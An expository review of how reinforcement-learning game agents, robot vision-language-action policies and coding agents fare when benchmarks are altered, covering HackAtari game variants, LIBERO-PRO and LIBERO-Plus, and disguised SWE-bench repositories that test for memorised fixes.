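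*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that researchers commonly test an agent in the same game it was trained on. They often add randomness, for example by sometimes repeating the agent's last action, so that it can't replay a memorised sequence of moves. But the maze, the colours and the opponent's habits stay the same, so any shortcut that worked in training also works in the test.

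### Earlier tests on altered games

Many Atari games have extra modes that change the speed or number of objects. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) trained DQN agents on the default mode of four games and tested them on other modes. In Freeway, a chicken must cross a busy road as many times as possible. In a mode with more and faster vehicles, the agents averaged 0.2 crossings. In a Space Invaders mode where the player's shields move from side to side, agents averaged 259 points.

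The researchers also trained new agents on each mode. In Space Invaders, the new agents averaged 754 points, so DQN could learn to play with moving shields. On the Freeway mode, even the new agents managed only 4.8 crossings. A skilled player might also struggle in faster traffic, at least at first. The original agents' low Freeway score could therefore mean either that they had learned the wrong thing or that the mode was harder.

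Two other test suites, CoinRun and Procgen, generate new levels automatically. Agents trained on few levels did worse on new levels than on their training levels, and training on more levels narrowed the gap. But training on varied levels doesn't guarantee that an agent learns what its designers intended. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) cites the finding that CoinRun agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

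An early experiment made the game Amidar easier. In Amidar, the player earns points for covering each line of a grid while avoiding enemies. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, filled in one line before the game began. The agent had slightly less to do, but its score fell to about a tenth. Blüml and colleagues later wrote that nobody had evaluated agents on simplifications. They overlooked this experiment, though their own study is far larger.

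### The argument from simplifications

An agent that plays well because it understands the game needs no new skill when someone removes a danger or stops a moving object, so its score should stay the same or rise. If the score collapses, the agent must have been succeeding in some other way. Blüml and colleagues conclude from such collapses that agents rely on shortcuts.

The clearest example is Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball. The paddle's height is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent can return the ball by following the opponent's paddle.

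*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a Pong agent that chose its actions by comparing the heights of the two paddles. This was visible because the agent used a decision tree, a series of simple questions that people can read. The ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal. An ordinary neural network is much harder to read. Researchers can map which parts of the image influence its choices, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that in Pong these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent was following the ball.

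The "lazy enemy" variant of Pong tests whether agents rely on the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball. The opponent stands still from the moment it hits the ball until the agent has hit it back. The ball is as easy to follow as before, and the opponent is no stronger. PPO agents that had typically won by 18 points now lost by 15, in a game that ends when one side reaches 21.

### Editing a game's memory

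The source code of these games isn't public, so researchers can't easily rewrite the rules. The HackAtari software instead changes the numbers that a game keeps in memory while it runs. In Freeway, for example, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black.

Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, but only one controls the paddle. The game immediately overwrites any change to the other. To create the lazy opponent, the software keeps writing the opponent's previous height into the controlling cell whenever the ball is heading towards the agent.

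By 2025, HackAtari offered more than 224 variants of 33 games. One variant stops all the cars in Freeway, which should make crossing trivial. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey and can earn points on the way by picking fruit and punching monkeys. Another variant removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, so she can climb safely.

### Agents and people on the same variants

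Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms that learn from screen images. Four were DQN and its relatives C51, M-DQN and i-DQN, and the other two were PPO and IMPALA, which uses a more complex network. They also tested agents that receive information about the objects on the screen. Most agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second.

The agents then played 17 original games and 32 variants without further training. The researchers ran 30 episodes of each version with each kind of agent, 10 for each of three random seeds. They reported the average of the middle half of the scores so that a few extreme scores would not dominate the result.

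For the comparison with people, 160 participants each played one of 15 games online. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15 minutes, and then played one variant for 15 minutes. The researchers excluded anyone who didn't finish, stopped playing or had technical problems. The appendix gives the final number as 128, or eight to nine people per game, but the main text gives both 128 and 134.

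### Removing the random player's score

Even random actions earn points in some games, and a variant can change how many. Blüml and colleagues therefore calculate the change in performance as

change = [(V − R_V) − (O − R_O)] / |O − R_O|.

O and V are the agent's scores on the original and the variant, and R_O and R_V are a random player's scores on the same versions. A result of 0 means no change, and −100% means the agent does no better than random on the variant.

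In Pong, a random player loses by about 20.6 points on both versions. PPO scored 38.6 points above that on the original and 5.6 above it on the variant, a change of −85%. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simpler formula that divides the change in raw score by the original score. Here it would give −183%, which is hard to interpret as a share.

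The correction matters even more in Asterix, where one variant replaces the main character with Obelix. M-DQN's score fell by only 10%, from 5,116 to 4,594. But a random player's score rose from 219 to 2,063, so points are much easier to get in the variant. After the correction, M-DQN's drop is 48%.

An unreliable random score makes the corrected figure unreliable. On a Bowling variant with only two pins, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, but the random player's score rose from 63 to 90, so the formula gives a change of −57%. The 63 is probably a mistake. Earlier researchers measured 23 for random play, and the study lists a score close to 63, with exactly the same confidence interval, for PPO on a different Bowling variant. With 23 in the formula, the change would be about −230%. IMPALA does worse than random on the variant either way, but neither percentage reliably measures how much skill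 it lost.

### Results

People scored higher on 13 of the 15 variants. The table shows eight of the games, with the original score first in each cell and the score on the variant second.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
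| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing, player turned red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Star Gunner, no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and Blüml and colleagues report even larger drops for the other algorithms. The 10 games include Bowling, where the result is doubtful, and Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, where people also did worse. The Bank Heist variant replaces two banks with police cars that chase the player, so it doesn't really make the game easier. The researchers suggest that people may have done worse on Ms. Pac-Man because they were tired, or because they had learned routes that didn't work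 in the new maze, which would be a mild form of the agents' problem.

Agents that received objects instead of raw pixels handled new colours much better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) introduced a method that hides everything on the screen except the objects. In Boxing, a PPO agent that saw only the objects' shapes scored 96 whether its player was white or red. On lazy Pong, its score fell from 19 to 12, a much smaller drop than ordinary PPO's. But when the cars stopped in Freeway, its crossings fell from 33 to zero. The decision-tree agents did best overall, losing less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games, but their scores also dropped sharply after some gameplay changes.

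Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, a team that included three of the HackAtari researchers, found a similar pattern in *JAXtari* (October 2026). They rebuilt the Atari games from scratch so that they could edit the rules directly, including details that memory editing can't reach, such as the position of ladders. They trained PPO agents on 15 rebuilt games and tested them on modified versions. Scores fell on most modifications, including simplifications, and on several games a change to the objects' appearance was enough to make agents that learned from pixels fail. The drops therefore don't depend on HackAtari's way of editing memory, but the tests again used PPO, so they don't show whether newer training methods would do better.

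### Shortcuts or unfamiliar situations?

Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variants partly because most agents had already done worse on them, so the figure of 10 out of 15 does not estimate how often an easier game makes an agent fail. Several variants outside the human study did not lower agents' scores. PPO scored slightly higher in Breakout when all the blocks turned red, and DQN's score in Star Gunner nearly quadrupled when the flying enemies stood still.

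A more basic objection is that the variants lie outside the training data, and a network can respond badly to an unfamiliar image even if it never learned a misleading cue. The Freeway agents had never seen a stationary car. They may have learned to wait until a car has passed, which works in ordinary traffic but fails if the car never moves.

The study includes another Freeway variant with stopped cars, apparently in different positions. PPO made 39 crossings in this variant, compared with 8 in the first, while IMPALA made 11, compared with 35. An agent that understood that stationary cars are harmless should have done well on both. In the *JAXtari* study, Delfosse and colleagues also note that small technical differences between two simulators of the same game can prevent an agent trained in one from playing in the other. An agent's performance can therefore collapse even when the change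 removes no cue that a person could identify.

The evidence for a shortcut in Pong is much stronger. The researchers suspected that agents relied on the opponent's paddle, an agent whose decisions could be inspected did rely on it, and performance collapsed when the paddle stopped being a useful cue. However, IMPALA lost only about 10% on this variant, so not every algorithm depends on the paddle to the same extent.

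Another way to test the argument is to train agents on the modified games. In the first HackAtari study, Delfosse and colleagues trained new PPO agents on these games for 10 million frames.

| Game and change | Original agents, original game | Original agents, variant | New agents, variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Freeway, all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
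| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

On the first three variants, the new agents did about as well as the original agents had done on the original games, so difficulty can't explain those drops. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even the new agents scored nothing, although people found these variants far easier than the originals. The monkeys in Kangaroo had been a source of points as well as a danger. Without them, an agent that starts by acting at random probably never earns a point, so it has nothing to learn from, whereas a person already knows that the kangaroo should climb to her joey.

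People have other advantages in this comparison. They understand roads, ladders and mazes before they start, and the study's website explained each game's aim and controls. A sample page for Freeway even stated that all the cars would be stopped. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variant, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Comparing each person's first game on the variant with later ones would show how much this learning helped.

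The people were also beginners, so their scores had little room to fall. On lazy Pong, they lost by 12 points and PPO lost by 15, but PPO had been winning easily on the original game. In Breakout, turning the paddle and ball red cut IMPALA's score from 303 to 76, which was still well above the people's average of 10 on the same variant. The results show that people's limited skill carried over better, not that people play every variant better.

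IMPALA scored zero on Kangaroo, even though its average across the variants stayed above the level of a human expert. The average can be that high despite such failures for two reasons. First, the expert's score comes from the original games. An expert would probably score far more on many of the variants, since beginners scored more than five times as much on the Frostbite variant as on the original. Second, the average leaves out the lowest quarter of the results, which removes many of the complete failures.

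These objections cast more doubt on the explanation that agents rely on shortcuts than on the finding that they fail when a game is made easier. When people improve greatly on a variant, as they did on Frostbite with still ice floes, an agent's collapse on it is good evidence that the agent's skill doesn't extend to a situation that someone who understood the game would find easy. To show that the agent relied on a particular shortcut, researchers need to identify the cue and test it separately, as they did in Pong.

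### General-purpose models

Models trained on large amounts of text and images share some of people's prior knowledge. *JAXtari* suggests testing whether this knowledge helps such models cope with modified games, but does not run the test. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 20 Atari games in their original form. The game pauses while the model decides what to do, and each run covers 30 seconds of play. PPO agents trained on a single game still came first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. The general-purpose models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced.

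Many of the models' mistakes concerned movement. In Freeway, GPT-5.4 said a blue car was still to the right of the chicken, as earlier images in the prompt showed, when it had already passed to the left. When Fu and colleagues repeated the question in cases with this kind of error, the models were wrong 39.3% of the time with the full history but only 10.7% with just the current image. If the cars stop, a model that makes this kind of error in the original game could do better simply because old images no longer mislead it. Its higher score on the variant would not show that it understood the game.

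Prior knowledge can also make a model more sensitive. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes SpireBench, a test that consistently renames every term in the card game Slay the Spire. The rules stay the same, but a model can no longer use what it has read about the cards under their usual names. The results showed that part of the models' performance depended on already knowing the game.

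## Do robot policies respond to the right changes?

The Atari agents failed after changes that should have made a game easier. Robots that follow written instructions can also make the opposite mistake and carry on as before when someone asks for something different.

### What LIBERO asks of a robot

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produce a short series of arm and gripper movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model already trained on large collections of images and text, and add a component that generates movements, called an action expert. They then train the system on recorded demonstrations. Roboticists call any system that turns observations into actions a "policy".

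The most common test for these models is LIBERO, a simulation in which a single arm handles household objects. It has 40 tasks in four suites. The Spatial suite varies where things are, the Object suite varies which object to pick up, the Goal suite varies what to do with it, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps. Testers usually run each task 50 times, and the simulator checks whether the robot reached the goal. The best policies succeed in well over 90% of runs.

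Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that these scores are weak evidence of understanding. They describe a task by its instruction, objects, surroundings, range of starting positions and rule for success. In LIBERO, only the starting positions differ between training and testing, and a person would hardly notice the difference. If a bowl always starts in almost the same place, a policy can reach for that place without finding the bowl in the image. It only has to recognise the task and repeat the movements from the demonstrations.

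### From above 90% to zero

For each task, LIBERO-PRO changes the appearance of the objects, their starting positions, the instruction and the surroundings. A changed instruction can be a paraphrase, such as "grab the bottle" for "pick up the bottle", or set a new task, such as picking up the bowl instead. The new tasks use only objects and actions that appear in the training data.

Zhou and colleagues tested three well-known policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. Their headline result, that success falls from above 90% to 0%, holds for OpenVLA and π0 when the objects move or the task changes, but other changes reduced success much less. The table gives the averages for two of the policies on the Object suite.

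| Change | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Objects restyled | 94% | 98% |
| Instruction reworded | 90% | 96% |
| New surroundings | 29% | 73% |
| Objects moved | 0% | 17% |
| New task in the same scene | 0% | 1% |

These results contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that policies can't follow slightly rephrased instructions. The effect of new surroundings also depends on the policy. OpenVLA did as well as the others on the original Object tasks but never succeeded at them in new surroundings.

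Success also depends on how far an object is moved. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once an object had moved by more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded at distances up to 0.4. π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs with moved objects on the Goal suite, but this average can be misleading because it combines tasks it nearly always completed with tasks it never did. It put the cream cheese in the bowl in 98% of runs and the bowl in the top drawer in 94%, but never put the bowl on the plate or the stove.

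Some of these failures may have another cause. In *APT*, a study of how to make policies follow unfamiliar instructions, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that moving objects in the Goal suite often means the robot has to steer around obstacles. Their own policy usually moved toward the right object but sometimes failed to avoid an obstacle. The modified task was harder, so not all of the drop is due to repeated movements.

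### Reaching for the wrong object

Zhou and colleagues also tested a policy on tasks that no longer made sense. The original instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and put it in the basket. When they replaced the bottle with a similar-looking salad dressing that wasn't in the training data, the policy still succeeded. When they replaced it with a can of alphabet soup, the policy made the same movements and tried to pick up the soup. It also moved the salad dressing to the basket when the instruction was "xxx". When they removed the target object, the arm followed nearly the same path.

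These examples come from individual runs, so they don't show how often this happens. But they suggest another possible explanation for the good results with reworded instructions. A policy that ignores the wording will do equally well with any paraphrase, so its 96% success rate on paraphrases would look like robustness. This explanation is more plausible because π0.5 almost never succeeded when instructed to do a new task in a familiar scene.

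A policy can therefore be right or wrong in two ways, depending on whether a change affects what it should do.

| | The policy acts differently | The policy acts as before |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant change:** the instruction now asks for the soup | Correct, if it picks up the soup | Too little sensitivity: it picks up the salad dressing |
| **Irrelevant change:** the table is a different colour | Too much sensitivity: it misses the salad dressing | Correct: it picks up the salad dressing |

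A test that uses only meaning-preserving modifications covers the bottom row. To detect too little sensitivity, a tester has to include modifications that change the meaning and check that the policy takes the new correct action. Checking only that its behaviour changed isn't enough, because a policy that knocked over the soup would also pass.

Moved objects are harder to classify. The instruction and the goal stay the same, so a competent policy should succeed as often as before, but it must move its arm differently. If the policy reaches for the old position, its success rate falls sharply because its movements are not sensitive enough to the change. A tester who records only success rates would see the drop and could easily conclude that the policy overreacts to small changes.

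### Why a policy can ignore its instruction

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to an imbalance in the training data. One demonstration contains many camera images, each paired with a movement, but only one instruction. If a scene nearly always appears with the same task, the policy can predict the movements from the images alone. The images then become a shortcut, like the opponent's paddle in Pong, and training does little to teach the policy what the words mean.

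The researchers describe this with a formula based on Bayes' rule:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ πᵖ(a | v) × L(ℓ | v, a).

The left side is the chance that the policy takes action a given image v and instruction ℓ. The first factor on the right is how likely the action is in that scene without any instruction, and the second is how well the instruction fits the action. Suppose the demonstrations make a policy 98% likely to reach for the dressing in one scene and 1% likely to reach for the soup. If the instruction is to pick up the soup, the second factor must be 98 times larger for the soup than for the dressing just to make the two actions equally likely. If the policy has learned nothing from the wording, the second factor is the same for every action, and the policy will reach for the dressing whatever the instruction.

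The method, APT, trains the two factors in turn. The action expert first learns to predict movements from images alone, then continues training with the instructions included. The first stage is meant to give it a general command of movement before it has to learn language from unbalanced data. In a separate pick-and-place test, adding this stage raised success with unfamiliar objects from 56% to 84%.

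On LIBERO-PRO, the best version of APT averaged a 27% success rate across moved objects and new tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5 and zero for OpenVLA and π0. But correcting one kind of insensitivity can apparently make another worse. LangForce, another method, directly strengthens the link between instructions and actions. Averaged over the four suites, it succeeded on 21% of new tasks, compared with less than 1% for π0.5. With moved objects, however, it succeeded in only 7% of runs, compared with 21% for π0.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that it relied so heavily on the instructions that it made too little use of the image.

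### LIBERO-Plus in 2026

LIBERO-Plus, a separate set of 10,030 variants, mostly covers the bottom row of the table. It changes the camera position, lighting, background, image noise, wording, object layout and the arm's starting position. A policy normally trains only on the original LIBERO tasks and attempts each variant once.

*RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy called ABot-M0, which succeeded in 96.75% of runs on the original tasks and 80.03% on the variants. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for its policy, from 97.5% to 78.4%, but the two policies had trouble with different changes.

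| What changes | ABot-M0 | SimpleMemVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| Background | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Image noise | 90.2% | 74.2% |
| Wording | 83.9% | 68.6% |
| Layout | 79.1% | 78.0% |
| Camera position | 65.7% | 76.9% |
| Arm's starting position | 60.8% | 68.4% |

Both policies use the same vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, so the differences must come from the rest of the design, the training or the testing. The policies' overall scores are nearly equal, so a buyer who compared only those would miss that one policy is much better when the camera is moved and the other when the instructions are reworded.

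These categories overlap in one respect. Yin and colleagues report that in every category except wording, the official instructions end with an added label such as "table 1", and that they passed these instructions to the policy unchanged. A variant with a new background can therefore also have a slightly odd instruction. Only the wording category replaces the whole instruction with a paraphrase.

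SimpleMemVLA's success rate also fell steadily across the benchmark's five difficulty levels, from 90.5% at level 1 to 56.3% at level 5. LIBERO-Plus assigned these levels according to how accurately four other models handled each variant. The decline therefore shows that SimpleMemVLA tends to fail where those models failed, but it doesn't show how performance degrades as the changes get larger.

The results for image noise do provide such a curve. SimpleMemVLA succeeded on 93% of variants with light fog, 80% with moderate fog and 39% with heavy fog. Motion blur lowered success less, from 100% at the lowest level to 76% at the highest. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policy can still work while the positions and outlines of objects remain visible. Heavy fog or blur would also make the task harder for a person, so part of this decline reflects lost information rather than sensitivity to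 changes that shouldn't matter.

### Similar scores, different sensitivity

Training can change a policy's sensitivity a great deal even when scores on the original tasks are close. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied FastWAM, a policy built on a video generator. They kept its architecture, data and amount of training fixed and changed only what it learned to predict besides its own movements. For LIBERO-Plus, they used a fixed random sample of 1,506 variants.

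| What the policy learns to predict | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus sample |
|---|---|---|
| Movements only | 95.3% | 45.6% |
| Movements and future video | 97.0% | 55.3% |
| Movements and a compressed description of future images | 98.2% | 64.5% |

From the first row to the last, success rose by about 3 points on the original tasks and 19 on the variants. Much of this difference is a ceiling effect, since a policy at 95% can gain at most 5 points. The odds of success improved slightly more on the original tasks, by a factor of 2.6 compared with 2.2 on the variants. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the new training objective made the policy better, but weaker evidence that it made the policy less sensitive.

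Comparing policies with nearly equal original scores avoids this problem. FastWAM with video prediction scored 97.0% on LIBERO and 55.3% on the sample of variants. A policy that Yu and colleagues built on an image-editing model scored 96.8% and 80.0%. The gap of about 25 points on the variants is far too large to be chance, and a ceiling effect can't explain it. But the two policies differ in several ways, and the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap.

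The benefit of predicting compressed images also depended on the kind of change. Predicting them instead of video raised FastWAM's success rate from 78.7% to 92.6% when instructions were reworded, but only from 24.2% to 25.4% when the camera was moved, and the rate fell slightly with new backgrounds. Learning to predict the next few moments may help a policy keep track of a task without teaching it to interpret an unfamiliar view.

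### Reasoning before each movement

*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) compared fine-tuned policies with general-purpose models that control a robot directly. A general-purpose model receives the camera images, reasons in text and writes the gripper's next position. Ordinary control software then moves the arm there.

On the original LIBERO tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.6% of runs at its highest reasoning setting and GPT-6.1 Sol in 76.2%. Both fell below 50% at medium effort. π0.5, which had trained on demonstrations of every task, scored 96.9%. The results for the two OpenAI models measure their capability but not their sensitivity, because the researchers didn't test them on LIBERO-Plus or LIBERO-PRO.

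They did test a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on both. It learned by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations, and was rewarded only when it completed a task. This training raised its score on the original tasks from 1.6% to 74.4%. The table compares it with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO.

| Change | π0.5 | Trained Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
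| Objects restyled | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Objects moved | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| New task in the same scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

π0.5 is more capable on the original tasks and copes better with restyled objects. But when the right movement changes, it nearly always fails, and Tang and colleagues report that it tends to carry out the task it learned in that scene. The Qwen model loses 17 points on new tasks, while π0.5 loses 96. The difference, the ratio and the odds ratio all give the same ranking here.

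On LIBERO-Plus, by contrast, π0.5 lost only 11 points and scored 85.7%, higher than ABot-M0 or SimpleMemVLA. The Qwen model lost 12 points. A tester who used only LIBERO-Plus would have concluded that π0.5 and the Qwen model were about equally sensitive, and would have had no evidence that π0.5 can hardly ever do a new task in a familiar scene.

Tang and colleagues took the π0.5 results from other publications, including Zhou and colleagues' tables, so the testing conditions may not match exactly. Small mismatches can't plausibly explain a gap between 57% and less than 1%, but they might matter for the closer comparisons. In the Long suite, a third of the Qwen model's runs ended because it reached the limit on how much text it could process in one run. Some of its failures may therefore reflect long reasoning rather than a misunderstanding of the task.

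The researchers suggest that the Qwen model follows new instructions because it reasons about the task, while π0.5 imitates demonstrations. When they cut Qwen's reasoning to about a quarter of its usual length, its success rate on the original tasks fell from 74.4% to 21.9%, so reasoning is clearly important to its capability. But they tested this only on the original tasks, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning affects the model's sensitivity to changes. Qwen and π0.5 also differ in size, training method and the way they control the arm. A fairer test would train one copy of a model on demonstrations and another by trial and error, then compare the two on new tasks.

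Some evidence suggests that what the Qwen model learned extends beyond LIBERO. It succeeded in 39.0% of runs on the Long suite before training on that suite, compared with 0.4% before any robot training. After further training on two tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, it completed 18 of 30 trials of those tasks on a physical robot it had never controlled, while the original model completed none.

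### Training on varied scenes

A developer can also reduce a drop in success by including the modifications in the training data. Ma and colleagues trained ABot-M0 on demonstrations from both tidy and randomised scenes in RoboTwin, a simulation of two-armed robots. With Qwen3.5-4B as its vision-language model, ABot-M0 succeeded in 85.9% of runs in tidy scenes and 85.1% in randomised ones. Versions with five other vision-language models also had gaps of less than 1 percentage point.

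Such a small gap is useful to someone who will run the robot in similarly varied scenes. But as Ma and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that a policy can generalise from tidy scenes to randomised ones, because the policy had already trained on both. ABot-M0's drop of nearly 17 points on LIBERO-Plus is better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar conditions, because there it had trained only on the original scenes.

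To keep the test informative, a developer could vary the lighting and background in training but leave the camera fixed, then test with a moved camera. The same approach works for instructions. If the demonstrations include several tasks in every scene, a policy can't succeed by repeating one movement, so training favors policies that use the instruction. The tester can leave some combinations of scene and task out of training, such as putting the soup in the basket in a particular scene, and then check whether the policy gets them right.

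## Do coding agents still fix bugs when familiar names are removed?

A robot policy trained in one scene can succeed there by repeating old movements. Similarly, a coding agent can rely on memory if its model was trained on the project that contains the bug, and perhaps on the fix as well. To measure how much agents depend on memory, researchers rename everything in a project and check whether the agent still fixes the bug.

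### Tasks that models may have met in training

SWE-bench Verified, one of the two benchmarks in the rewritten-code experiment, consists of 500 issues from public Python projects such as the web framework Django. The projects' developers have already fixed every bug, and the agent never sees the tests used to check its fix. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. But the code, the issues and the developers' fixes are all on the internet, where companies collect training data.

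In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out details they could know only from training. All three, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced parts of human-written fixes. Gemini wrote out the corrected code from just a task's ID, and Opus quoted a comment from the original file word for word. OpenAI has stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark.

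Memory can even supply information that the task leaves out. In one task, the hidden tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had probably added an option with this name around version 4.1.

There may be many such cases. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its earlier models had often failed, and judged 59.4% of them, or about 82, to be extremely difficult or impossible because of faulty tests or descriptions. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard for September 2026 lists Claude Opus 5 at 97%, or 15 failures in 500 tasks. If the leaderboard used the same tasks, Opus 5 passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Either the audit overstated the tasks' difficulty or the model used information that isn't in the issues.

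Passing the tests doesn't prove that a repair is correct, either. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests, which rejected 19.78% of the previously passing repairs from 30 leading agents.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, ran their own recall test on the benchmark. Human experts split each issue into pieces, from the general to the specific, and showed a model the task's ID and the first few pieces, but not the code, the repair or the tests. After each round, the experts checked whether the model's answer contained details that the prompt hadn't given away, and decided whether to reveal more. They graded the evidence on a scale from recalling nothing specific, to the right files or functions, to the logic of the repair, to actual lines of the repair or its tests. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks,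 and recalled actual lines or test details on more than 18%.

The 18% figure is more convincing than the 65%. A programmer who knows Django could guess that a bug in checking usernames is in a file called `validators.py` without having seen the repair. *The SWE Bench Illusion* found that models could identify the faulty file from the issue alone with up to 76% accuracy, but they could also have been guessing. Running the recall test on issues written after a model's training would show how often it can guess correctly without having seen the answer.

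### Disguising a repository

Chen and colleagues then built SchrodingerRepo, which shows an agent a repository disguised by four kinds of change, applied separately or together.

| Change | What is different for the agent | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten issue | The bug report has new wording and a new order | A second model and a human engineer check that nothing important is missing |
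| New names | The project's folders, files, classes, functions and variables have new names | Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same |
| Reordered definitions | Functions and classes appear in a different order within a file | Anything that other code needs first still comes first |
| Rewritten code | The code near the bug looks different but behaves the same | The project's tests give the same results, so the bug is still there |

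To rename a project, the program splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently. Django's `QuerySet` class, which represents a collection of database records, becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` can become `Ledger` in other names too. The real code keeps its old names. A translation layer between the agent and the computer inserts the new names into everything the agent reads and restores the old ones in each command before the computer runs it. The project therefore runs as before, and the usual tests can check the repair.

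Reordering and rewriting change the code itself. To reduce computation, the researchers made these changes only in files or passages that the human-written fix had changed. They also had people compare 100 random examples of each kind of change with the originals. Each agent attempted three differently altered versions of each task, and the table gives the average success rates.

| Model | Original | Issue rewritten | New names | Reordered | Code rewritten | All four |
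|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 42.3% |

Making all four changes together lowered success by 6.0 to 14.4 points. New names had the largest effect of any single change, lowering success by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and for DeepSeek the four changes together had no more effect than new names alone. Rewriting the issue made no difference to either GPT model's success, so it doesn't seem to depend on recognising the issue's exact text. The milder rewrites that Mahmud and colleagues sampled at random lowered success by at most 6.7 points.

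Gemini's 14.4-point drop isn't comparable with the others, because the researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. All four models' scores were also well below the best of 2026, so the results may not apply to the strongest agents.

### More searching for the same repair

The disguise also made the agents work much harder.

| Model | Actions per task, original | Actions per task, disguised | Increase in actions | Increase in input tokens |
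|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5 | 33.1 | 62% | 161% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3 | 19.8 | 76% | 255% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 46.2 | 99.8 | 116% | 254% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 51.0 | 92.4 | 81% | 136% |

Input tokens rose faster than actions because each action adds to the history that the model must read before the next one.

DeepSeek had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in actions. Chen and colleagues suggest that it explores more and can therefore recover information that the old names provided. As a result, its input tokens per solved task, including those from failed runs, rose from about 1.4 million on the original repositories to 5.5 million on the disguised ones. It also took 33% more actions on the rewritten issues, although they hardly affected its success.

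Most of the extra actions went into finding the bug. Moving around the repository, searching, reading files and running small experiments made up 83.6% of DeepSeek's additional actions and 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's. Editing and testing made up the rest. We have to compare these shares with the original runs, because if exploration already accounted for about 80% of the actions there, the agents were doing more of everything.

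One Django task illustrates the extra searching. Django automatically creates a method called `get_FOO_display()`, where `FOO` is the field's name, and the bug was that this method replaced any version the user had written. The fix was to check whether the method already existed before creating it. In the original repository, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` in the folder for database models and found the right file at once.

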